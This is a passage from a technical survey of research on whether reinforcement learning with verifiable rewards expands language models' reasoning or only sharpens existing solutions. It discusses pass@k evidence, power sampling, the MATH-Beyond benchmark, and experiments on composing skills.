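The result here also depends on the starting point. Zhou and Li measured the narrowing from step 50 because the original Qwen2.5-3B produced answers in a valid format less than 3% of the time. With 256 attempts per puzzle, the final model solved 39% of the puzzles, compared with 23% for the original model. Early training made correct answers more accessible, at least partly by teaching the format, and later training narrowed the set of puzzles the model could solve. At step 275, the model solved no puzzle that it had missed at step 50.

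A public series of GRPO checkpoints showed a weaker form of the same pattern on Countdown. Supplying an opening raised completion from 10.4% to 18.8%. On ordinary mathematics problems nobody can list all the solutions, so Zhou and Li compared the first calculation in each answer. On a school problem about how many cookies someone baked last year, Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the final count in 10 of its 59 correct answers. Its RLVR-trained version never did so in 64 attempts and mostly set up the same equation. It still solved the problem reliably, so pass@k doesn't show the loss of the other method.

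Narrowing isn't inevitable. In the OLMo-3 family, which went through two stages of fine-tuning before RLVR, RLVR raised pass@1 from 51% to 61% and pass@64 from 78% to 83%, with only a modest drop in the variety of first calculations. Zhou and Li also undid some of the narrowing in their own model by blending its later layers with weights from step 50, which raised the share of valid solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

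### Sharpening the base model without training

If RLVR only makes likely answers likelier, a good enough sampling method should be able to do the same to an untouched base model. Karan and Du tried this with a method called power sampling. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

They found that $\alpha = 4$ worked best. This resembles sampling at temperature 0.25, but temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for the tokens that follow. Suppose opening A leads to one answer with probability 40%, and opening B leads to three answers with probability 20% each.

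| Sampling method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16% | 84% |
| Power sampling, $\alpha=4$ | 84% | 16% |

Low temperature prefers B because B is the likelier opening. Power sampling prefers A because A leads to the likeliest complete answer.

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, since it runs over every possible answer. Karan and Du use a standard workaround, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The software writes a block of text, picks a random point in what it has written so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability

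$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing one text from the other. The unknown sum cancels. After ten such attempts the software adds the next block. The whole process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and it uses no verifier and no training.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
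|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not covered. Its pass@k on MATH-500 was also higher than GRPO's for every $k > 1$. However, lowering the temperature alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary sampling. Karan and Du report larger gains over GRPO for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO was a weak baseline there, since it raised the MATH-500 score by less than a point and lowered the HumanEval score. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster sampler for the same distribution, and this sampler matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

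Power sampling recovered less of the gain from training in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with GRPO on three base models. On MATH-500 it recovered between 18% and 27%. On recent AIME problems it gave no consistent gain, and it more often ended in repetition or without an answer. The baseline already used temperature 0.6, which makes the recovered share look smaller. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because power sampling recovered about 60% of GRPO's advantage in the table above even when measured from the low-temperature scores. A likelier reason is that GRPO changed the model more in this study. The trained model's answers on AIME were twice as long as the base model's, while in Karan and Du's experiment GRPO lengthened answers by only about a tenth.

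This counts against a narrow version of the sharpening claim, that training favours the answers that are already most likely under the base model, but not against the broader version, that training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. RLVR has a verifier, so it can promote a correct answer that is unlikely under the base model, while power sampling promotes likely answers whether they are right or wrong.

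Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the gain. They generated each answer with Qwen3-4B-Base but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0%, this hybrid 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%. Forcing only the first word to be "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. Later choices contributed more but were hard to imitate. Inserting "Wait" at fixed places, to mimic the trained model's self-checking, reduced the score to 4.5%.

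At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. Only the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear. The trained model's choices may therefore help on problems that it no longer solves in its own samples. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the base model couldn't have produced the hybrid's solutions.

### Training length and model size

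Many of these experiments used short training runs. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL suggests that earlier studies may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model began to explore. But in the longest run by Yue and colleagues, more training made the narrowing worse.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 |
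|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they followed another model through 300 steps of DAPO. Its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. So continuing a standard run on one subject doesn't seem to help. This is weaker evidence about long runs designed to keep the model exploring, or about runs on the scale of R1-Zero's. That run lasted 10,400 steps and drew more than ten times as many samples as the run in the table. Between ProRL's first and second checkpoints, gains rose from 36 to 48 questions and losses from 163 to 175, which is no sign of a collapse or a breakthrough.

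The effect of model size is harder to determine. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, net losses shrink from about 5% of solved questions at 1.5 billion parameters to 1% or less at 14 billion. This might mean that larger models retain more of what they could solve before training, but the training recipes differed and the larger models had fewer questions left to gain. The largest model in any of these comparisons has 32 billion parameters, a limit that Wen and colleagues attribute to the cost of RLVR. The evidence for sharpening is fairly strong for open models up to that size under standard recipes, but applying it to much larger models is extrapolation.

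## Evidence that trained models solve problems the base model misses

*Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that RLVR can do more than sharpen. Its method, ProRL, trains for much longer than most studies do. The second version went through 3,000 steps on a mix that included mathematics, science problems and puzzles. Like DeepSeek, the team also reset the reference model during training.

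With more attempts, the base model can solve some of the problems that only ProRL seemed able to solve. On the dice and hard graph-colouring puzzles described earlier, the base model solved every problem within a few thousand samples, so training had made rare successes common. The strongest evidence for ProRL comes from Boxnet, another of the puzzles, where it still solved more problems than the base model when Wu and colleagues allowed 16,384 attempts per problem. Even there, the base model could have a success rate of up to about one in 5,500 on a problem it missed every time.

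*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain on Boxnet with a different model. After only 200 steps of training, entirely on mathematics, Qwen3-14B-Base's pass@1 on Boxnet rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. So a gain on Boxnet doesn't require thousands of steps or any practice on puzzles. On most of the paper's other benchmarks, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell. The paper notes that large gains in pass@k tend to appear where the base model rarely succeeds, as ProRL's developers also reported.

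### Answers that run out of room

A base model can also miss a problem because it hits the limit on answer length before finishing. To separate this from other failures, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 RL-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, using eight answers per problem from each model. Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers within the limit, getting finished answers right more often, and solving problems that the starting model finished all eight times but never got right. Yang calls the third part reach. Because either model can miss a problem by bad luck, Yang subtracts the reverse case, in which only the starting model succeeds.

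Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. When ProRL's second version was tested on physics with the same limit of about 8,000 tokens as in its training, the whole gain came from finishing more answers within that limit.

Yang then rechecked 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved.

| Result of the recheck | Problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model solved it within 56 more attempts | 87 |
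| Trained model was no longer the only one to solve it when both wrote new answers | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
| The starting model's physics was wrong every time | 3 |

Yang read another 23 such problems without drawing more samples and found two more real differences, bringing the total to five. ProRL's second version accounts for two of the five, and the other 19 models share the remaining three. Longer training may therefore have helped, though the numbers are small. But across the models whose developers state how long they trained, the number of steps hardly predicted reach.

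Yang's definition of reach excludes any problem where the starting model leaves even one of its eight answers unfinished. Including problems that it never got right, whether or not it finished every answer, would raise ProRL's figure to 6.7 points. For three trained models whose starting models often ran out of tokens, including ProRL's second version, the starting models solved 44% of these added problems when allowed 64,000 tokens. A language model also searched the failed answers for the step that had made the difference. In 56 of the 57 cases where a single step decided the result, it found that the starting model had written that step somewhere in its answers but had not turned it into a correct solution.

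The main physics set also limits how much reach could appear, because Yang kept only problems that another untrained model sometimes solved. A harder set without this filter gave similar results, with reach of at most 1.8 points.

### A benchmark made from failures

On many standard benchmarks, base models solve nearly every problem within a thousand attempts, which leaves few for a trained model to add. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from problems that base models still miss after that many attempts.

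They started with 53,682 problems from DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR, two public collections used for RLVR. They kept problems with whole-number answers and removed multiple-choice questions and questions that needed a picture. Next they dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. To guard against wrong answer keys, they kept only problems for which one of two much stronger models, GPT-5-Mini or o4-mini-high, reproduced the listed answer. They also removed exact copies of problems in standard tests.

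Each of 21 open models attempted the remaining 184 problems 1,024 times. At least one model failed on 181 of them, and all 11 base models failed on 41. The problems cover ordinary school mathematics, and GPT-5 gave them a median rating of 4 out of 10 for how hard people would find them.

The test of a trained model is how many problems it solves that its starting model missed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

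| Trained model | Method | Missed by starting model | Solved after training, within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| ProRL, first version, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| ProRL, second version, 1.5B | RLVR | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | RLVR | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

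Mayilvahanan and colleagues count all these successes as expansion, but some may be noise. If the base model had a one in 10,000 chance of solving each of the 115 problems on each attempt, a second batch of 1,024 samples per problem would solve about 11 of them, as many as ProRL's second version did. The benchmark's instructions sensibly call for sampling the base model again before training it. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, since the answers are whole numbers.

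If a model has probability $q$ of failing a problem in all 1,024 attempts, the chance that it fails in one batch and succeeds in the next is $q(1-q)$, which is at most a quarter. Sampling an unchanged model twice would therefore make at most 46 of the 184 problems, on average, look newly solved through sampling noise alone. All the RLVR counts are below 46, and both distillation counts are well above it. So the benchmark gives good evidence that distillation made new problems solvable and much weaker evidence that RLVR did.

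The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two methods, because the models and training data also differ. Still, the benchmark draws on a collection that DeepScaleR's developers released, so their model's training data probably included some of these problems, yet it solved only six. Skywork-OR1 did best of the RLVR models. Its developers trained it at a higher temperature and took steps to keep its outputs varied, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest may have helped it explore.

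### Starting from earlier checkpoints

Most of the models in these comparisons had already learned from worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested whether this affects the result. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They then trained each copy in three ways: RLVR alone, fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, and the same fine-tuning followed by RLVR on the same problems.

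After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When fine-tuning came first, it greatly raised pass@32, and the RLVR that followed slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening results largely from the earlier fine-tuning, which had already shown the model solutions to the same problems.

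From about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onwards, however, direct RLVR roughly matched fine-tuning followed by RLVR at 32 attempts per problem. In this experiment, RLVR without prior fine-tuning expanded the range of problems the model could solve. When fine-tuning had already made most of that gain, RLVR instead made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Studies that start after fine-tuning can therefore miss an expansion that RLVR could have produced on its own.

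The experiment has a few weaknesses. It used at most 32 samples, whereas many of the curves in the previous section crossed only at tens or hundreds of samples. The base model had eight worked examples in its prompt. The trained models had none, but their training had rewarded correct formatting, so some of the gain may come from formatting. Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported results omit them.

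Direct RLVR was also less effective on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining data greatly increased its gains on these problems, but quadrupling the model's size did not. This suggests that RLVR depended on suitable material in the pretraining data. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat RLVR when models had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem.

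Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, propose two conditions for a gain at pass@128. Pretraining must have covered the task only thinly, and the training problems must be ones the model does not already solve but that are within its reach. They argue that these conditions explain much of the disagreement in the literature, because studies that found no gain mostly used mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily.

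### Discovery before sharpening

The comparisons in the previous section stopped at 32 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on a pretrained trillion-parameter model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing, which they describe as a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. If so, a study could find either effect depending on when it took its first measurement. Similarly, Zhou and Li's much smaller Countdown model solved more puzzles than its base model after 256 attempts, although most of its later training narrowed what it could solve.

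The early rise in pass@1024 means the model's effective support expanded, but not necessarily that it learned new reasoning. Before training, the model rarely wrote out its steps. The reward included a point for following the required format, and the length limit gradually rose from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during training. Learning to lay out and finish an answer could account for part of the gain.

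Tang and colleagues themselves describe the discovered patterns as dormant after pretraining. They also call the model's pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound" and argue that RLVR cannot invent a mathematical technique missing from the pretraining data. A plateau on a set of competition problems doesn't establish that limit. Testing it would require knowing which techniques the data lacked, then checking whether the trained model ever used one.

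### Rare correct moves in chess

Chess makes it easier to see what training changes, because software can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The researchers estimated the probability of each legal move by averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning.

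On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. But it also more often strengthened the model's most probable wrong move while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

A move just under the 5% cutoff still appears often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce it. At 4%, it has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. A sequence of such moves can still be too rare to sample in practice, but modest gains at each step can bring the whole solution into effective support, as in the earlier example of three unusual moves.

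The discoveries and the strengthened mistakes largely cancelled out. In the main comparison, pass@16 rose quickly early in training for the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, but it hardly changed for the larger models and fell slightly for some of them. For these larger models, using the same compute for more pretraining could raise pass@16 more than reinforcement learning did.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether training had simply raised every move's probability to a fixed power, as in Karan and Du's sampling method. A fixed power described the average change moderately well, but the best-fitting power varied widely between positions, so training had done more than make the models' most likely moves more likely.

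### When each model wins

Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the same kind of training can raise pass@k on one benchmark and lower it on another. In this setting, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. For each problem, some strategies always succeed and the others always fail. Training keeps the strategies that worked on the largest share of similar training problems and drops the rest, without changing the relative probabilities of those it keeps.

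If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of strategies that survive for a problem and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of valid ones, the trained model's success rate is

$$s_{\text{RL}} = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy from the set. Suppose the base model chooses the only valid strategy 0.1% of the time. If that strategy survives and the survivors together had a probability of 1%, the success rate rises to 10%. If it doesn't survive, the success rate falls to zero.

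The theorem applies this to a whole benchmark. Let $N$ be the number of samples per problem and $\alpha$ a share of the problems, with $N > \ln(4/\alpha)$.

| | Base model wins | Trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| On at least a share $\alpha$ of problems | No valid strategy survives training | Base success rate is at most $1/(4N)$ |
| On all but a share $\alpha/4$ of problems | Base success rate is above $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ | Trained success rate is above $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ |
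| Guaranteed lead in pass@N | More than $\alpha/2$ | More than $\alpha/4$ |

With 1,024 samples and $\alpha$ at 20%, the two thresholds are success rates of 1 in 4,096 and 1 in 342. The base model scores more than 10 points higher than the trained model if training removes every valid strategy on a fifth of the problems and the base model's success rate is above 1 in 342 on at least 95% of all problems. The trained model scores more than 5 points higher if the base model's success rate is at most 1 in 4,096 on a fifth of the problems and the trained model's is above 1 in 342 on at least 95% of all problems.

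The proof starts from the fact that a model whose success rate is above $\ln(4/\alpha)/N$ fails $N$ times in a row with probability below $\alpha/4$. The winning model therefore solves nearly every problem within $N$ attempts. The losing model cannot solve a share $\alpha$ of the problems in the first case, and has at most a one-in-four chance on that share in the second.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they are hard to meet. The second case implies that the trained model's pass@N is above 56%, so it doesn't cover even Boxnet, where Qwen reached 51.0%. Problems with success rates near one in $N$ are still important for real models. On a benchmark full of problems just above that rate, training mostly risks lowering pass@N, while a benchmark full of problems just below it leaves room for improvement.

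In this setting, the trained model can outperform the base model without using any strategy the base model lacked. A higher pass@1024 therefore shows that training expanded the model's effective support, but doesn't show that training created a new method.

Cheng and colleagues also looked directly for new strategies. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from its trained version, then used a language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of occurrences, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, a faster way to search an ordered list.

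Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacks a strategy. If it uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a set of 16 will miss that strategy 44% of the time. A second batch of base-model answers would also contain some strategies absent from the first, so the 12.7% should be compared with the share of strategies that are new in that second batch.

### New proofs from frontier models

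In late 2026, models from leading developers began to settle famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody had found these proofs before, so they weren't in the models' training data. But a new proof can still lie within a base model's effective support, since a model can combine familiar steps in an order that nobody has written down. Outsiders can't check this because they can't sample the base model on the same problems. The training recipes are also unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from reinforcement learning, from solutions supplied by people or other models, or from searching through many attempts.

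## New combinations of skills the model already has

A model that never solves a problem may still be able to carry out every step of the solution. It might reliably factorise and check remainders, yet never do one after the other when a problem requires it. Such a model has less to learn than one that can't factorise at all, although both receive zero reward.

### Measuring the whole and the parts

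Qu proposes taking two measurements before training starts. The first, full-solution support, is the model's pass@k on a problem at the largest k that is practical to run. The second, primitive coverage, measures how well the model can do the individual steps, or primitives, of a solution. The researcher splits a verified solution into steps, gives the model the correct state before each step, names the operation to perform, and records how often the model gets it right. Primitive coverage is the lowest of these success rates, because a single step that the model can't do is enough to make the solution fail.

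| Regime | Whole solutions | Parts | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Turn up in samples | Mastered | Make existing solutions more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Rare or never seen | Mastered | Put the parts together |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare or never seen | At least one missing or unreliable | Supply the missing part |

A model can also appear to solve a problem while failing on the problem's parts. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurement. The model may be using a different method or a memorised answer, or the tests of the parts may be badly designed.

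Most of the sharpening results described earlier are amplification. Reinforcement learning might produce something new without outside solutions when the model already has the skills a task needs but has trouble combining them.

### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this case with 25 functions that transform a string, for example by removing its vowels or doubling every letter. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, so the model couldn't guess from a name what the function did. To teach the functions, they showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code for one function at a time, sampled answers and kept the correct ones. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorise what each name stood for.

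The reinforcement learning stage used only the functions' names and a check of the final string. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets, trained on one and tested on combinations from the other. A model trained on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), got 64% of new pairs right. It also got 27% of three-function chains right, despite never training on chains that long. On chains of four, accuracy rose from about 1% to about 15%. A model trained only on single functions reached about 90% on those, but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains.

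On chains of five functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On single functions and pairs, which the starting model could usually solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. Whether the same training run looks like sharpening or expansion therefore depends on how hard the test problems are.

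The kinds of mistakes the model made also changed. Before reinforcement learning, it ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, for example by applying only one function, and in over a third it misread how the functions were nested. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, it never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was an error within a single function.

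Some of the skill at combining functions carried over to a different task. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on both the string functions and the basic skills of Countdown, then ran reinforcement learning on string problems alone. Accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17% to 35% after practice on combined string functions, compared with 20% after practice on single ones. Accuracy on four-number puzzles reached only about 6%. A model that had the string training but not the Countdown fine-tuning failed completely. A habit of combining steps can transfer between tasks because they share the same weights, but here the model still needed to learn the basic steps of Countdown.

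### Why filtered self-training learned less

Yuan and colleagues also tried filtered self-training on the same pairs. Even after several rounds, the model reached only 15% on new pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on chains of three.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, offer an explanation using an invented grammar in which software can check every step. They pretrained a small model from scratch on sequences of single rule applications, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens, and its reward depended only on the format and the final letter. The harder problems could not be solved within that limit by applying one rule at a time. The model could save tokens by merging rules, such as combining the two above to replace "bae" with "a" in a single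 step. It could also write an invalid shortcut that happened to end on the right letter.

Both training methods produced shortcuts. Filtered self-training improved faster at first, but most of its shortcuts were invalid and its progress soon levelled off. The model trained with GRPO increasingly produced valid shortcuts and reused them across problems.

The difference may come from how the methods treat wrong answers. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the correct answers and five of the six wrong ones. Filtered self-training trains only on the correct answers, so it copies the shortcut and discards the wrong answers that are evidence against it. GRPO compares each reward with the group average of 0.25, so before rescaling, a correct answer counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. The shortcut's total is $0.75 - 5 \times 0.25 = -0.5$, so it becomes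 rarer.

### When no combination ever succeeds

GRPO needs at least one success to make that comparison. In Qu's digit-string experiment, three small models knew both rotation and addition, but only Gemma learned to combine them. In some runs, Qu also added 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations to the fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. The table gives pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning.

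| Fine-tuning beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
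| Rotation, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

A hundred examples of the combination were enough for every model that knew both operations to start learning it, but had no effect on models that knew only rotation. So knowing both operations did not teach a model to combine them, but it made examples of the combination much more effective. Very rare successes were also enough to learn from, since Gemma went from one success in a thousand attempts to nearly one in four. Qu acknowledges that these experiments don't yet establish that knowing the component skills predicts anything beyond what can already be predicted from whether the model sometimes produces the full solution.

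Qu's failures are consistent with the success of Yuan and colleagues, who taught composition without any worked combinations. Their model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so practice on pairs earned rewards from the start. In Qu's terms, Yuan's training problems were cases of amplification, and only the longer test problems were composition-limited. Qu's two Qwen models had no successes to amplify. Qu also rewarded an answer only if every intermediate string was right, while Yuan and colleagues checked only the final one, which makes a first success easier to get.

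The same difference may explain a result that Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, describe as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with scrambled number symbols, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chain three to five parts. If the fine-tuning data included two-part chains, accuracy on the longer chains improved substantially. If the data covered only the separate skills, reinforcement learning achieved nothing. However, the reinforcement learning problems never included two-part chains, so a model that couldn't yet chain parts had no easier problems to get its first rewards from.

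### Practising parts and practising wholes

Short tasks are easier to check, but rewarding a model for single skills may not teach it to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on data structures such as arrays and search trees. Training on single insertions and deletions gave little or no improvement on sequences that mixed them. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly kept or improved performance on single operations.

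The gap was widest on a task that requires merging results from separate branches of a calculation. Every model did the individual steps almost perfectly, but the one trained on single steps scored nearly zero on longer problems. The model trained on whole problems did much better, though its score also fell sharply as problems got longer.

He and colleagues explain the gap with a bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate on single-step practice and $T$ the number of steps in a full solution. Then

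$$\Pr[\text{failure on the whole}] \le C_T\, \varepsilon$$

where $C_T$ measures how much more often some situation arises in full solutions than in practice. It is at least $T$. With 20 steps that look just like the practice, a 1% error rate gives at most a 20% failure rate. But suppose every full solution contains a situation that makes up only 0.1% of the practice. A model could get it wrong every time, score 99.9% in practice and never finish a solution. If the situation never arises in practice, as with some merges, perfect practice scores guarantee nothing.

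Experiments in mathematics show a similar pattern. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of skills, teaching each skill separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they still failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. After reinforcement learning on the original problems, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 40.3% of three-problem chains and one with 30 billion solved 58.5%. Adding two-problem chains to the training raised these scores to 69.4% and 78.4%. The models could already solve many of the longer chains without this practice, so the result is better evidence that practice at combining problems transfers to longer chains than that it creates an entirely new ability.

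### When the reward favours the right step

Even if a model has all the skills and sometimes succeeds, a reward for the final answer can favour the wrong steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that chooses one of several fixed skills at each of $S$ steps. Training changes only how likely it is to pick each skill at each step. For every such choice they define the task-advantage ratio:

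$$\rho = \frac{\Pr[\text{verifier accepts} \mid \text{model picks this skill}]}{\Pr[\text{verifier accepts} \mid \text{model picks another}]}$$

On average, an update makes a choice more likely if $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose that, throughout training, $\rho$ is at least $1+\alpha$ for the right skill at every step, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$, and below 1 for every wrong skill. Barzilai and colleagues prove that RLVR then finds the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows roughly with $S^2$.

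This condition holds if partly correct work still helps. If each wrong step halves the chance of a correct final answer, picking the right skill instead of a wrong one doubles that chance, however long the solution is. The condition nearly fails in the parity problem, where the model has to multiply a hidden selection of bits, each +1 or −1. Any wrong selection gives the right product half the time, so one more correct choice helps only if all the others are correct. With 20 bits and a model that starts by guessing, $\alpha$ is about one in 524,000.

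Whether the condition holds can also depend on the base model. In one example, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The verifier always accepts "1, 1", and accepts "2, 2" only when the input is 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step. After starting with 1 it succeeds with probability $p$, and after starting with 2 with probability $(1-p)/2$, so for the choice to start with 1

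$$\rho = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

which is above 1 only if $p$ is above one third. A model that starts above that threshold learns to be right every time. One that starts below it settles on "2, 2" and is right half the time, even though it began with every skill it needed and a reasonable chance of writing "1, 1".

The $S^2$ in the theorem counts updates, and the analysis assumes that the trainer keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. If a model picks the right skill half the time and each wrong step halves its chance of success, its initial success rate on an $S$-step solution is $0.75^S$, or about one in 315 for 20 steps and one in 1.8 million for 50. For long solutions, finding the first successes can therefore take far more computation than learning from them.

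### What pretraining has to supply

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly which combinations of skills appeared in a commercial model's pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. In testing, they counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

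No training range improved pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Training on 11 to 14 operations, where the base model sometimes succeeded, raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 points. Gains disappeared when the training problems were far harder than anything in pretraining. As with strings, the model gets rewards on combinations slightly beyond those it has learned, and the improvement extends to longer ones, an effect that curricula use deliberately.

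Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the setting of the problems. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When school problems made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer ones. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Although 1% is a small share of the data, it is still many examples, since pretraining used 10 billion tokens and 1% of that is about 100 million.

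The next experiment divided a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and mid-training, which here means next-token training on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations. Using most of the compute for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. Using 80% for reinforcement learning, after a little mid-training, worked better on harder problems. Worked solutions therefore helped even where reinforcement learning could make progress without them.

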